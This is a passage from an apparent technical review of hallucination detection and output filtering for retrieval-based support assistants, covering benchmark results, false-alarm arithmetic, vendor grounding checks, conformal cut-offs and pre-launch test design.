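A swapped answer usually concerns another subject, so similarity detects it easily. The hallucinations in HaluEval and RAGTruth stay on the subject, and the combined score was useless for detecting them. On HaluEval, it flagged every faithful answer but missed 5% of the hallucinated ones, which is slightly worse than flagging everything. With the cut-off set to catch only 80% of the hallucinated answers, it still flagged 90% of the faithful ones.

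The judge raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed a third of the hallucinations. It gave a one-word verdict instead of a score, so Sinha couldn't adjust a threshold to make it catch 95%. Sinha estimated that embeddings set to catch 67%, the same share as the judge, would still flag about 78% of the faithful answers, so the judge has an advantage even at the same detection rate. The exact percentages are less certain, because the judge's false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14% and the RAGTruth figure is based on 65 faithful answers.

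### Whether HaluEval's errors are real

Li and colleagues' published prompt shows that ChatGPT was instructed to write the errors in HaluEval and was given the right answers. Chen and colleagues class these errors as prompted, and found them so easy to detect that a trained detector scored 0.996. Belikova and Rykov also list HaluEval as synthetic. Sinha, however, describes the errors as real hallucinations and concludes from them that similarity measures cannot detect real hallucinations.

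HaluEval also has a second part with natural errors. People judged 19.5% of its 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to contain a hallucination. But Sinha used pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, which only the synthetic part has.

A trained detector can easily catch some errors that a similarity score misses. "Labour Party" and "Conservative", for example, are about equally similar to a text on British politicians, so a similarity score may not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. A trained detector can use any pattern in its training examples, including patterns unrelated to the source, possibly including answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, both in its main datasets and in HaluEval, and that simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do. In HaluEval,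 the cause may be the prompt, which let ChatGPT use about five more words than the correct answer had, a large difference when the correct answer is a single word.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides further evidence of such shortcuts. Comparing only the wording of the hallucinated and correct answers, without the source or any signal from a model, gave an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The same kind of comparison was no better than chance on RAGTruth. A high score on HaluEval can therefore come from how the benchmark was written. The comparison isn't usable as a detector, because a working assistant never has the correct answer to compare with.

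Both sets of results still support narrower conclusions. Sinha's are good evidence against relying on embedding similarity, which failed on RAGTruth's natural errors as well as HaluEval's synthetic ones. They don't establish that a judge works well on natural errors, because Sinha ran the judge only on HaluEval. Chen and colleagues' score of 0.996 shows that a detector can learn to recognise how one model writes wrong answers when asked to. The detector's score of 0.671 on RAGTruth is more relevant to a developer choosing a detector.

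Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 detection methods on RAGTruth, most of which use a model's internal signals, and all had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57. That seems to contradict the AUCs above 0.8 that RAGLens and the second-model detectors achieved on the same collection. The difference may come from the amount of data, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers, about 400 for training and 100 for testing. Their results suggest that such detectors need many labelled examples, but not that they can't work.

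### What the scores mean for 1,000 answers

Most benchmarks contain far more unfaithful answers than a good assistant produces, which makes a check's flags look more reliable than they would be in service. The plain judge's results on RAGTruth illustrate this. Chen and colleagues report a precision of 0.482, a recall of 0.856 and an accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) of 0.806. They don't report the false-alarm rate, but it follows from these three figures. Let *u* be the share of unfaithful answers in the test:

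1. The judge correctly flagged 0.856*u* of all answers and missed 0.144*u*.
2. A precision of 0.482 means 0.518/0.482 = 1.075 wrong flags for every right one, so the judge wrongly flagged 1.075 × 0.856*u* = 0.920*u*.
3. Misses and wrong flags together make up the 19.4% of verdicts that were wrong. So 1.064*u* = 0.194, and *u* is about 18%.
4. The wrong flags therefore amount to 0.920 × 18.2% = 16.8% of all answers. Since 81.8% of the answers were faithful, the false-alarm rate is 16.8/81.8, or about 20.5%.

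Now suppose that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are unfaithful. The judge catches about 43 of the 50 and misses 7. It also flags about 195 of the 950 faithful answers. Only 18% of its flags are right, compared with 48% in the benchmark, even though the judge is exactly as good as before. The general formula, with recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*, is

precision = *Ru* / (*Ru* + *F*(1 − *u*)).

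The same calculation for other checks gives these results:

| Check and source of its error rates | Unfaithful answers caught | Missed | Faithful answers wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, RAGTruth | 43 | 7 | 195 | 18% |
| Fine-tuned detector, RAGTruth | 35 | 15 | 83 | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini judge, HaluEval | 34 | 16 | 67 | 34% |
| Combined similarity score, RAGTruth | 47 | 3 | 833 | 5% |

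The first two rows show that using the fine-tuned detector instead of the judge would wrongly flag 112 fewer good answers but let through eight more bad ones. That is a reasonable tradeoff for questions about part numbers, but probably not for reset instructions on a pump that may restart. For half of the judge's flags to be right at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20.5% to 4.5%.

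Some of the 195 false alarms may be real errors, because RAGTruth's original annotators missed many hallucinations, and correctly flagging one of those would have counted as a false alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also about two years old, and a current model may well make fewer mistakes. But even if a judge had half the false-alarm rate and the same recall, about 70% of its flags would be wrong if only 5% of the answers were unfaithful.

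The share of unfaithful answers also affects checks that return a score instead of a verdict. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, on 44 benchmarks of model failures, including RAGTruth. Jev usually ranked failures above acceptable answers, with a median AUC of 0.886, and cost 63 times less than the LLM judges that normally score these benchmarks. However, its average probability didn't match how common failures were in each benchmark, so a cut-off of 0.5 could be far too high or too low. The researchers suggest choosing the cut-off from ten labelled examples. This corrected badly placed cut-offs, raising F1 where Jev had flagged too little, but ten examples are too few for fine adjustment, and F1 fell by 0.025 on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels.

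### Manuals

None of these benchmarks focuses on technical documents. The first to do so was probably *DelucionQA*, which Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built at Bosch from the manual of the 2023 Jeep Gladiator, a pickup truck. They wrote 913 questions, retrieved text with four search methods and had GPT-3.5 answer. Three crowd workers then judged every sentence of 2,038 answers, and 738 answers (36%) contained a hallucination.

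The errors occurred naturally and resemble those a support desk would worry about. When the search missed the right passage, GPT-3.5 gave the voice command "Hey Chrysler", which doesn't exist in the car. Another answer gave the key fob's range as several hundred feet, but the manual says it is 66 feet. In other cases, the search found the right passage along with unrelated text, and GPT-3.5 added a false last sentence to an otherwise correct answer.

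Sadat and colleagues tried four simple checks. The best two each had an F1 of 0.64 for hallucinated answers, compared with about 0.55 for flagging every answer. One looked for long stretches of wording shared by the answer and the manual, and the other used embedding similarity. A check that flagged an answer when more than a fifth of its keywords were missing from the retrieved text scored only 0.31. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The workers who labeled the answers were also chosen for their English and reliability, not for their knowledge of cars.

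*RAGBench* (2024) tested four detectors on the technical collections DelucionQA, EManual and TechQA. A GPT-3.5 judge had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance. DeBERTa, a small language model, reached 0.86 on TechQA and 0.76 on EManual but only 0.64 on DelucionQA, where the evaluation toolkit RAGAS reached 0.70. A detector's rank on one technical collection therefore did not reliably predict its rank on another.

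### Code and tool output

IT support assistants often answer from configuration files, test results and command output as well as from manuals. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) published the first benchmark that covers code, tool output and documents together and marks the exact unsupported words, in *Beyond Document Grounding*. They started with correct answers, had a language model propose one or two small changes to each, and used software to make them, so the position of every error is known. In one example, the changed answer calls a nonexistent function, `set_active_device`. In tool output, the typical error is a wrong file name, count, version or status.

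They then trained a 2-billion-parameter detector on 145,250 examples. The table compares it with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model used as a judge without special training.

| Source of the answer | Trained detector, exact words (F1) | Trained detector, whole answer (F1) | gpt-oss-120b, exact words (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.835 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.907 | 0.331 |
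| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.942 | 0.602 |
| Software READMEs | 0.866 | 0.984 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.974 | 0.658 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | 0.818 | Not tested |

The judge did reasonably well on documents but much worse on tool output and code. Detectors built for ordinary text also failed on code. The original LettuceDetect scored 0.17 for identifying the exact hallucinated words. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck caught every hallucinated answer, but its precision was 50%, the same as flagging every answer, because half of the answers were hallucinated. Kovács and colleagues found that the judges mostly marked correct new code as unsupported because it wasn't in the source files. A support assistant will have the same problem when it writes a command with the user's own server name or file path, because the finished command won't appear in any manual.

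The trained detector scores lowest on RAGTruth, the only collection in the table with natural errors. When the task is to mark the exact words that are wrong, part of the gap comes from the labels. An error edited into an answer has clear boundaries, while people often disagree about where a natural error begins and ends. On a different benchmark, Belikova and Rykov compared one annotator's marks with those that most other annotators agreed on and found an average F1 of only 0.65. But the detector also scores lowest on RAGTruth when it judges whole answers, where these boundaries don't matter.

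The scores on code and tool output therefore probably overstate how well the detector would do on a model's own mistakes. Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test and removed 23, but used only automatic checks on the new labels for the other sources. They also caution that the benchmark doesn't measure how often hallucinations occur in practice.

Very little of this testing resembles equipment maintenance. DelucionQA has natural errors but covers only one car's owner's manual and answers from one 2023 language model. The tool-output test is the closest to reading logs, but it has only 617 test answers, all from software development, and any errors in them are synthetic. A team whose assistant works from pump manuals or alarm logs can't use any of these tables to determine how accurate a check would be for them.

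## What an output filter does with a failed check

When a grounding check flags an answer, the output filter needs to respond in a way that works for both good and bad answers, because most flags may be false alarms.

### Five possible actions

Suppose the retriever has now found the 3.1 procedure for the pump controller, and the assistant replies: "Isolate the motor at breaker Q2. Hold RESET for five seconds. Check that F12 has gone from the display." The manual supports everything except the breaker's name, so the check flags the first sentence.

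| Action | What the technician gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A message that the assistant can't answer | Two good steps are lost. |
| Delete | "Hold RESET for five seconds. Check that F12 has gone from the display." | The isolation step is gone. |
| Rewrite and check again | "Isolate the motor. Hold RESET for five seconds…" | It takes longer, and the rewrite may contain a new error. |
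| Warn | The whole reply, with a note that the manual doesn't mention breaker Q2 | The technician may ignore the note. |
| Send to a person | A reply from a support worker, after a wait | It uses staff time. |

Some of these actions work poorly when false alarms are common. With the plain judge's error rates on RAGTruth, a filter would act on about 238 of every 1,000 answers, and 195 of those would be faithful. If a support worker spent three minutes on each flagged answer, the reviews would take about 12 hours. A general warning would appear on almost a quarter of all replies, usually faithful ones, and users would probably stop reading it. A note attached to the words "breaker Q2" gives the technician something specific to check.

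Rewriting also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a filter that retries until an answer passes tends to select errors that its check can't detect. The same judge misses about 14% of unfaithful answers. If the first draft and two rewrites are all unfaithful, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.856³, or about 37%.

### How deletion can make a procedure dangerous

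The check was right to flag breaker Q2, since opening the wrong breaker could leave the motor live. But deleting the sentence also removes the instruction to isolate the motor. A technician who follows the remaining reply will press a button that starts the pump immediately.

A second check wouldn't catch the omission because the manual supports both remaining sentences, which raises the share of supported sentences from two thirds to 100%. The filter would need to rewrite the deleted sentence to remove only the unsupported detail and keep the safe instruction, "Isolate the motor".

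Deletion can also remove a true warning. If the retriever supplies only the 2.x passage, the filter would delete the model's unsupported advice to isolate the motor and keep the 2.x reset instruction.

Treating a procedure as one unit is therefore safer. If any step fails the check, the software can withhold all the steps and show the manual's own procedure, or hand over to a human agent if it can't find one. Deletion works better for sentences that nothing else depends on, such as an unsupported remark about how common the fault is.

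### What repair does to an answer

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared deletion with two richer forms of repair. A trained detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth answers. Software split these into 7,926 claims, and a language model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims below 50% went through three versions of the repair process:

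- The first version deleted them all.
- The second tried to replace each claim with the most similar piece of source text, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a further check.
- The third asked a small language model to rewrite the claim. If the rewrite failed the check, the software tried the replacement and then deletion.

The further check rejected text with numbers, dates or names absent from the source, then estimated support again. Three language models, given the same prompt, judged whether the finished answers still contained hallucinations.

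| | Original | Deletion only | With replacement | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Judged hallucinated by Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged hallucinated by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged hallucinated by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

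Each additional repair option kept more of the answer but left more answers with a hallucination, according to all three judges. The ranking of the options is more reliable than the percentages, because before any repair the Qwen judge rejected 74% of the flagged answers that people had labelled as clean, and the Gemma judge rejected 98%.

In one published example close to technical support, an answer told the user to scroll down to the "Default browser" section, which the source called the "Web browser" section. Rewriting corrected the name, while deletion removed the step. In another example, the software replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, which came from the source but was useless as a replacement. It would still count as a success in the figures for text kept.

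The process also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that had no labelled hallucination, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Only 40% of the claims that the process treated as unsupported overlapped a hallucination that people had marked. Some of the others may be errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, but a support team would still have to expect many needless edits. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful, so the study doesn't establish which of the three methods is best.

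### How companies' filters are configured

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, has a check that gives a model's response one score for grounding in a source and another for relevance to the user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. If the source gives the capitals of Britain and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score.

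The developer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99. When a response scores below either minimum, the service can replace it with a prewritten message, or take no action and return only the result of the check. Returning only the result lets the developer's own software choose between a rewrite, a warning and a handover. This suits the pump assistant better, because one fixed message can't cover what the technician shouldn't touch in each case.

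Bedrock also has two versions of the check. The Classic version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, and supports English, French and Spanish. The Standard version allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing and covers more languages. The same response can score differently in each, so a developer who changes version has to test the minimum scores again. The version can change by accident, because the service returns to Classic if a settings update omits the version.

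In *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, Gupta (2024) demonstrates a strict filter that blocks responses scoring below 0.85 for grounding. Gupta supplied an Amazon shareholder letter as the source and asked about the company's work on quantum computing, which the letter didn't mention. The model described Amazon Braket, a real quantum-computing service. The filter blocked the response because it scored 0.01.

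Microsoft's check also takes the response and its sources, plus the question if the task is question answering. The developer sets the domain to medical or general and the task to summarization or question answering. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only a yes-or-no result and a slower mode that explains which parts lack support. Microsoft recommends the slower mode for development and debugging.

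An optional correction feature, still in preview, rewrites the response to agree with the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, it changes "SuperWidget v2.1" to "v2.2" to match the source. If the source were the 2.x manual for a pump running firmware 3.1, the same operation could replace a true statement about the pump with a false one. In another example, the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", but the corrected response omits the date and reads "The interest rate is 4.5%." A corrected support answer could omit a condition such as "on firmware 2.x" in the same way.

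OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, part of its Guardrails software, instead takes the response and the address of a document collection, then searches that collection for evidence. An answer can therefore pass because of a document that the assistant never retrieved. If the collection holds both pump manuals, the check may compare a 3.1 answer with the 2.x procedure.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft | OpenAI Guardrails |
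|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sources sent with the response | Sources sent with the response | Results of a new search |
| Result | Grounding and relevance scores | Yes or no, with an optional explanation | Confidence that the response is hallucinated |
| Effect of a higher threshold | Blocks more | No threshold to set | Flags less |
| Suggested starting threshold | 0.7, for conversations in Standard | None | 0.7 |
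| Limits | 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of question, 5,000 of response | Officially English only, with length limits that depend on the mode | Accuracy tends to fall as the collection grows |

A threshold of 0.9 is strict in Bedrock but lenient in OpenAI's check, so the two are easy to confuse. The check itself can also fail. If the checking model returns output in the wrong format, OpenAI's software marks the response as not flagged and adds an error message. Unless the developer's code checks for that message, the user receives an unchecked answer.

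OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about the finances and operations of three companies, half of them hallucinated. When GPT-4.1 mini, the default model, caught 90% of the hallucinations, its precision was 78.9%, so it also flagged about a quarter of the acceptable statements. Its AUC fell from 0.914 with a 1 MB collection to 0.802 with a 105 MB one, so a large archive of manuals could make the check less reliable.

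An older example, OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), has a language model score each sentence of a customer-service reply 0 or 1 on accuracy, relevance, policy compliance and coherence. A sentence passes only if it scores 1 on all four. The example reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00, but it counts accurate replies as the cases to find, so the recall means that every sentence from an accurate reply passed. It doesn't measure the share of hallucinations caught. If 97% of the test sentences came from accurate replies, a check that passed everything would get the same two scores.

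### Checking an answer while it appears

Many assistants stream their replies, displaying the words as the model writes them. Streaming shortens the wait for the first words, but the filter can't check a sentence until the model finishes it. A technician may read "Hold RESET for fifteen seconds" and act on it before the software compares it with the manual.

OpenAI's *streaming output* lets developers choose whether users see a response before its checks finish. By default, every check finishes before the user sees anything. With streaming, the checks on the response run while the words appear, so users may briefly see bad content.

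A compromise is to check the reply in pieces. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes how the company's guardrail software collects a set number of tokens, checks them, and includes the last few again with the next piece so that the check covers text spanning the boundary. By default, the user receives each piece before the check runs. If a piece fails, the stream stops with an error, but the user still has the text already sent. A developer can choose to send each piece only after it passes.

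By default, Bedrock holds back one or more pieces of a streamed response until the check finishes, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For Bedrock agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default piece length of 50 characters, the length of "Hold RESET for fifteen seconds to clear fault F12." Longer pieces need fewer checks and give each check more context, but the user waits longer for each piece. During streaming, the relevance check accepts the whole response if any one piece is relevant, so the user may see all of an irrelevant response before the service marks it irrelevant.

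Streaming a procedure is unsafe even if the filter checks each step before showing it. If the third step fails the check, the technician has already seen the first two and may have left the machine half reset by following them. The software should hold the procedure until all of it passes, though it can stream an introductory explanation in the meantime.

The length of the delay depends mostly on the check. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 200-token reply takes four seconds to write. A small trained detector adds a few hundredths of a second. OpenAI's check took a median of seven seconds with GPT-4.1 mini, which would bring the total to 11 seconds. With GPT-5, the median was 34 seconds, and the slowest 5% of checks took almost nine minutes or more. A developer who uses such a model needs to set a time limit and should treat a check that exceeds it as failed.

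### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off of 0.7 is only a starting point, and it doesn't tell the developer how many bad answers will get through. Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off for claims that comes with a statistical guarantee. The developer first picks an acceptable error rate *α*, such as 20%, then follows these steps:

1. Collect *n* past questions as a calibration set. Have the assistant answer them, split the answers into claims and label each claim as supported or unsupported.
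2. Give every claim a support score, for example with an entailment model.
3. For each question, find the smallest safe cut-off. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the cut-off, this is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the answer. If there are no unsupported claims, it is 0.
4. Sort these *n* values from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. This value, called a quantile, becomes the cut-off for all future questions.
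5. Delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above it.

A new question has its own smallest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the question comes from the same source as the *n* calibration questions, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions when sorted with theirs. The filter removes all the unsupported claims if that position is *k* or lower. The probability of this is *k*/(*n* + 1), which the choice of *k* in step 4 makes at least 1 − *α*. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) prove the guarantee this way in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They also show that, if no two cut-offs are equal, the probability exceeds 1 − *α* by less than 1/(*n* + 1).

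For a small example, suppose that nine calibration questions have these smallest safe cut-offs:

0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.62, 0.88.

For a target of 70%, *k* is 10 × 0.7 = 7, and the seventh value is 0.45. For 80%, *k* is 8 and the cut-off rises to 0.62. Here is what the two cut-offs do to an answer based on the 3.1 manual:

| Claim | Supported? | Score | 70% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
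| F12 indicates loss of inlet flow. | Yes | 0.97 | Kept | Kept |
| Cut the power to the motor first. | Yes | 0.58 | Kept | Deleted |
| Hold RESET for five seconds. | Yes | 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
| Enter service code 4471. | No | 0.15 | Deleted | Deleted |

The second claim scores lower because it paraphrases the manual's "isolate the motor". Both cut-offs remove the invented code, but the stricter one also removes the safety step. The guarantee limits unsupported claims but doesn't protect supported ones, so a higher target can produce a more dangerous answer.

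For a target of 95%, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the filter would have to delete everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration questions, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. If they record only whether the retrieved passages support a claim, it covers faithfulness but not correctness.

### What the guarantee costs

A filter can meet a high factuality target by deleting nearly everything, because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims and so counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the group that built TRIVIA+) found that high targets often left answers empty or too short to be useful. They tested biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions, and supplied reference text meant to be sufficient for every question, which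 is better than real retrieval would provide.

They therefore propose reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim and, among those, the share whose claims are all true. They also measure how often a filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question. Their "false positive rate" is the share of false claims that survive the filter. The false-alarm rate measures the opposite error, the share of faithful answers that a check wrongly flags.

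In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested two models on three sets of 60 questions. The assistant could search up to three times, using what it found to write the next query. Without the filter, 56 to 76% of the answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, 95.8 to 97.2% were, but only 10 to 51% of the answers kept any text, and the filter kept 4 to 31% of the claims.

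The worst case was GPT-4o mini on questions that people had typed into a search engine:

| Target | Answers with any text left | Fully supported, among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

At the stricter targets, the filter removed most of the answers and hardly improved the rest. This is probably partly because the score multiplies a passage's embedding similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and similarity scores tend to miss wrong details. The filter did better on trivia questions, where about half the answers kept some text at the 95% target, and 94 to 95% of those were fully supported.

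The calibration sets were also small. Each had 30 questions, so for a 95% target *k* is 31 × 0.95 rounded up, or 30. The cut-off is therefore the highest of the 30 values, and a single unsupported claim with a high score can make the filter delete most of what the assistant writes. The formula predicts a success rate of 30/31, or 96.8%, which is close to what Rehman and Yeh observed. The guarantee held even though the assistant had become almost useless on some questions.

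The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one cut-off for eight subjects with a target of 80%. With Mistral 7B, 85.6% of the filtered answers about inventions were free of false claims, but only 73.3% of those about landmarks were. With Gemma 3 12B, the share ranged from 65.1% to 87.7% across subjects. A support assistant could likewise meet its overall target while doing badly on shutdown procedures if it did well enough on part numbers.

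One solution is to calibrate each subject separately, but that requires labelled examples for every subject. Rubashevskii and colleagues instead train a small network to predict from the question's embedding how strict the cut-off should be. They divide the claim scores by that prediction and calibrate the results on separate data. With Mistral, this brought all eight subjects to between 79.0 and 81.5% without subject labels. However, the ordinary and adaptive filters both removed about 82% of the correct claims. The claim scores came from the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer, so a filter that compares claims with passages might keep more correct claims.

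The guarantee can fail altogether when future answers differ from the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller models, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially for mathematics. They point out that a change in how users phrase their questions, or in the software that splits answers into claims, could also cause such a difference. A support team should therefore recalibrate when it replaces the model or adds a product line.

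They also replaced 10, 25 or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. The success rate fell sharply as the share of these distractors rose. Adding enough distractors to the calibration set restored the target success rate, but it also made the cut-off stricter and left many more answers empty. The underlying problem, which moving the cut-off can't fix, was that the scores couldn't reliably separate the distractors from true claims.

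In Chen and colleagues' tests, a larger scorer didn't necessarily help. An entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat language models that rated each claim, and Qwen3 0.6B did as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. They report that the entailment model was more than 100 times as efficient as the language models. Their estimates for a single 2,000-token call make it only about 29 times as efficient as gpt-oss-20b, but several of their experiments averaged five ratings per claim, which would raise the figure to nearly 150. Under either estimate, a developer has little reason to start with a large scorer.

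### Selecting passages with the same recipe

The same calculation can reduce the text that goes into the prompt. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, calibrate on passages that a language model has labelled as relevant:

1. Score each relevant calibration passage by its similarity to the question.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and take the one in position *k*, using the same formula for *k*.
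3. For a new question, keep every retrieved passage that scores at least that high.

With nine relevant passages and an 80% target, the filter uses the eighth-highest score as its cut-off. A new relevant passage is equally likely to rank in any of ten positions relative to those nine, so it has at least an 80% chance of being kept. Unlike the guarantee for claims, which protects the user from unsupported text, this guarantee protects useful text from deletion.

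On a collection of news reports, the conformal method removed 22% of the retrieved text when set to keep 95% of the relevant passages, and a score for factual quality rose from 0.69 to 0.72. When set to keep 80%, it removed 53% of the text, and the score was 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from the original. Keeping the top 30 passages for each question removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant passages. The conformal method's advantage is that the developer can choose that percentage in advance.

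The filter still can't keep a passage that the retriever didn't find. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter with a 90% target and a keyword search that returned ten passages. They measured how many questions had at least one passage above the cut-off, and had a language model rate the consistency of the answers.

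| Collection | Questions with a passage above the cut-off | Consistent answers without the filter | Consistent answers with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechQA (IT support) | 93.8% | 49.3% | 50.9% |
| DelucionQA (car manual) | 89.3% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| EManual (electronics manuals) | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| TAT-QA (financial reports) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

The filter made almost no difference to results on TechQA and DelucionQA but clearly worsened them on EManual and TAT-QA. Geissler and colleagues explain that when the search often misses the right passage, the calibration scores no longer represent the passages the assistant needs, and the guarantee fails. They suggest using the figures in the second column as a warning. If the share is well below the target, the developer should improve the search before filtering its results. A high share doesn't prove that the search works,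 because a passage from the wrong firmware manual can also score above the cut-off.

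## Testing an assistant before launch

Published scores for models, checks and filters can't be combined to predict how well one company's assistant will work. The support team therefore has to test the finished system on its own questions, and should decide beforehand which results would stop the launch.

### Where the questions come from

The quickest way to get test questions is to have a language model write them from the manuals, but real questions are shorter and harder. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions about a university faculty with 322 that students supplied in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. The students asked mostly about a few administrative topics, but they also asked about matters that the generated questions never covered. Assistants that did well on the generated questions did much worse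 on the students', and tuning on the generated ones led to choosing a slower search method.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also reports lower scores on human-written questions than on generated ones, although the systems ranked in a fairly similar order. Generated questions can therefore help compare two search settings early on, but they can't be used to estimate how often customers will get a wrong answer.

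A support desk can take test questions from its tickets and chat logs. These include requests that the documents can't answer, which a question generator working from those documents tends to leave out. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set built at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre, by merging 2,320 user messages into 1,512 distinct questions. An AI agent drafted reference answers using only sources it had opened, and a human reviewer accepted, edited or rejected each draft.

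An old ticket's reply needs checking before it becomes a reference answer. Among 2,211 ticket threads at Argonne, 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved, and 319 resolved threads had never been marked complete. A correct reply can also be incomplete. In the ticket pilot in *Mind the Gap* (2026), software splits each of the assistant's answers into claims and compares them with the human responder's resolution. A claim is correct if the resolution supports it, incorrect if the resolution contradicts it, and unverifiable if the resolution doesn't cover it.

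The pilot's accuracy figures leave out unverifiable claims. This is risky for a pump assistant, because an invented service code would probably be counted as unverifiable. An expert should check these claims against the manual.

Filtering can also make a realistic test too easy. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 500 simulated scenarios from about 350,000 customer-support transcripts, choosing only from scenarios in which GPT-5.5 could successfully produce the conversation. This removes broken scenarios, but also any that were too hard for GPT-5.5.

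### Cases to add on purpose

A random sample of tickets may contain very few dangerous or contradictory cases, so the team has to add them.

| Group | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ticket | How do I replace the inlet filter? | The expert's answer |
| No answer in the documents | How long must the inlet be dry before F12 appears? | State that the manual doesn't give the time |
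| Wrong version | How do I clear F12 on 3.1? (Only the 2.x manual is indexed.) | Withhold the 2.x steps and explain why |
| Conflicting documents | Two service bulletins give different reset times. | Show the conflict or hand over |
| Shorthand and typing errors | "f12 wont clr fw3.1" | The same answer as for the full question |
| Hazardous task | Any reset that can start the motor | Every step, in order, including isolation |
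| Situation outside the procedure | F12 returns straight after a correct reset. | Hand over |

The team can create many of these cases in pairs by taking a question that the assistant answers correctly, removing the relevant passage from the index and asking again. The first run tests for needless refusals, and the second tests whether the assistant refuses when it should. *RefusalBench* used a similar method, introducing flaws into answerable questions. To test version handling, the team can ask the same question about version 2.x, about version 3.1 and without naming a version. To test shorthand, it should keep the original spelling from the tickets.

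Before anyone sees the assistant's answers, an expert should label the test questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The team should then report the results for these hazardous questions separately. If 20 of 300 questions are hazardous and the assistant gets five of those wrong and everything else right, its overall score is 98.3%, but its score on the hazardous questions is 75%.

The groups correspond to known kinds of failure, but the number of cases in each is a matter of judgement.

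### Finding the first stage that failed

A single score can't show the team what to repair, so it needs at least one measurement for each stage.

| Stage | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Share of the required passages that are among the first *k* results (recall at *k*) |
| Refusal | Share of unanswerable questions answered, and share of answerable questions refused |
| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support |
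| Correctness | Share of answers that an expert accepts for the user's equipment |
| Completeness | Share of the required points that the answer includes |

Suppose the reference answer for F12 has four required points and the assistant leaves out only the isolation step. Completeness is then 75%, but faithfulness can still be 100%.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, used stage-by-stage measurements to diagnose an assistant that answers software developers' questions from documentation. Their evaluation software examines each failed run in this order:

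1. Did the assistant run without a technical error?
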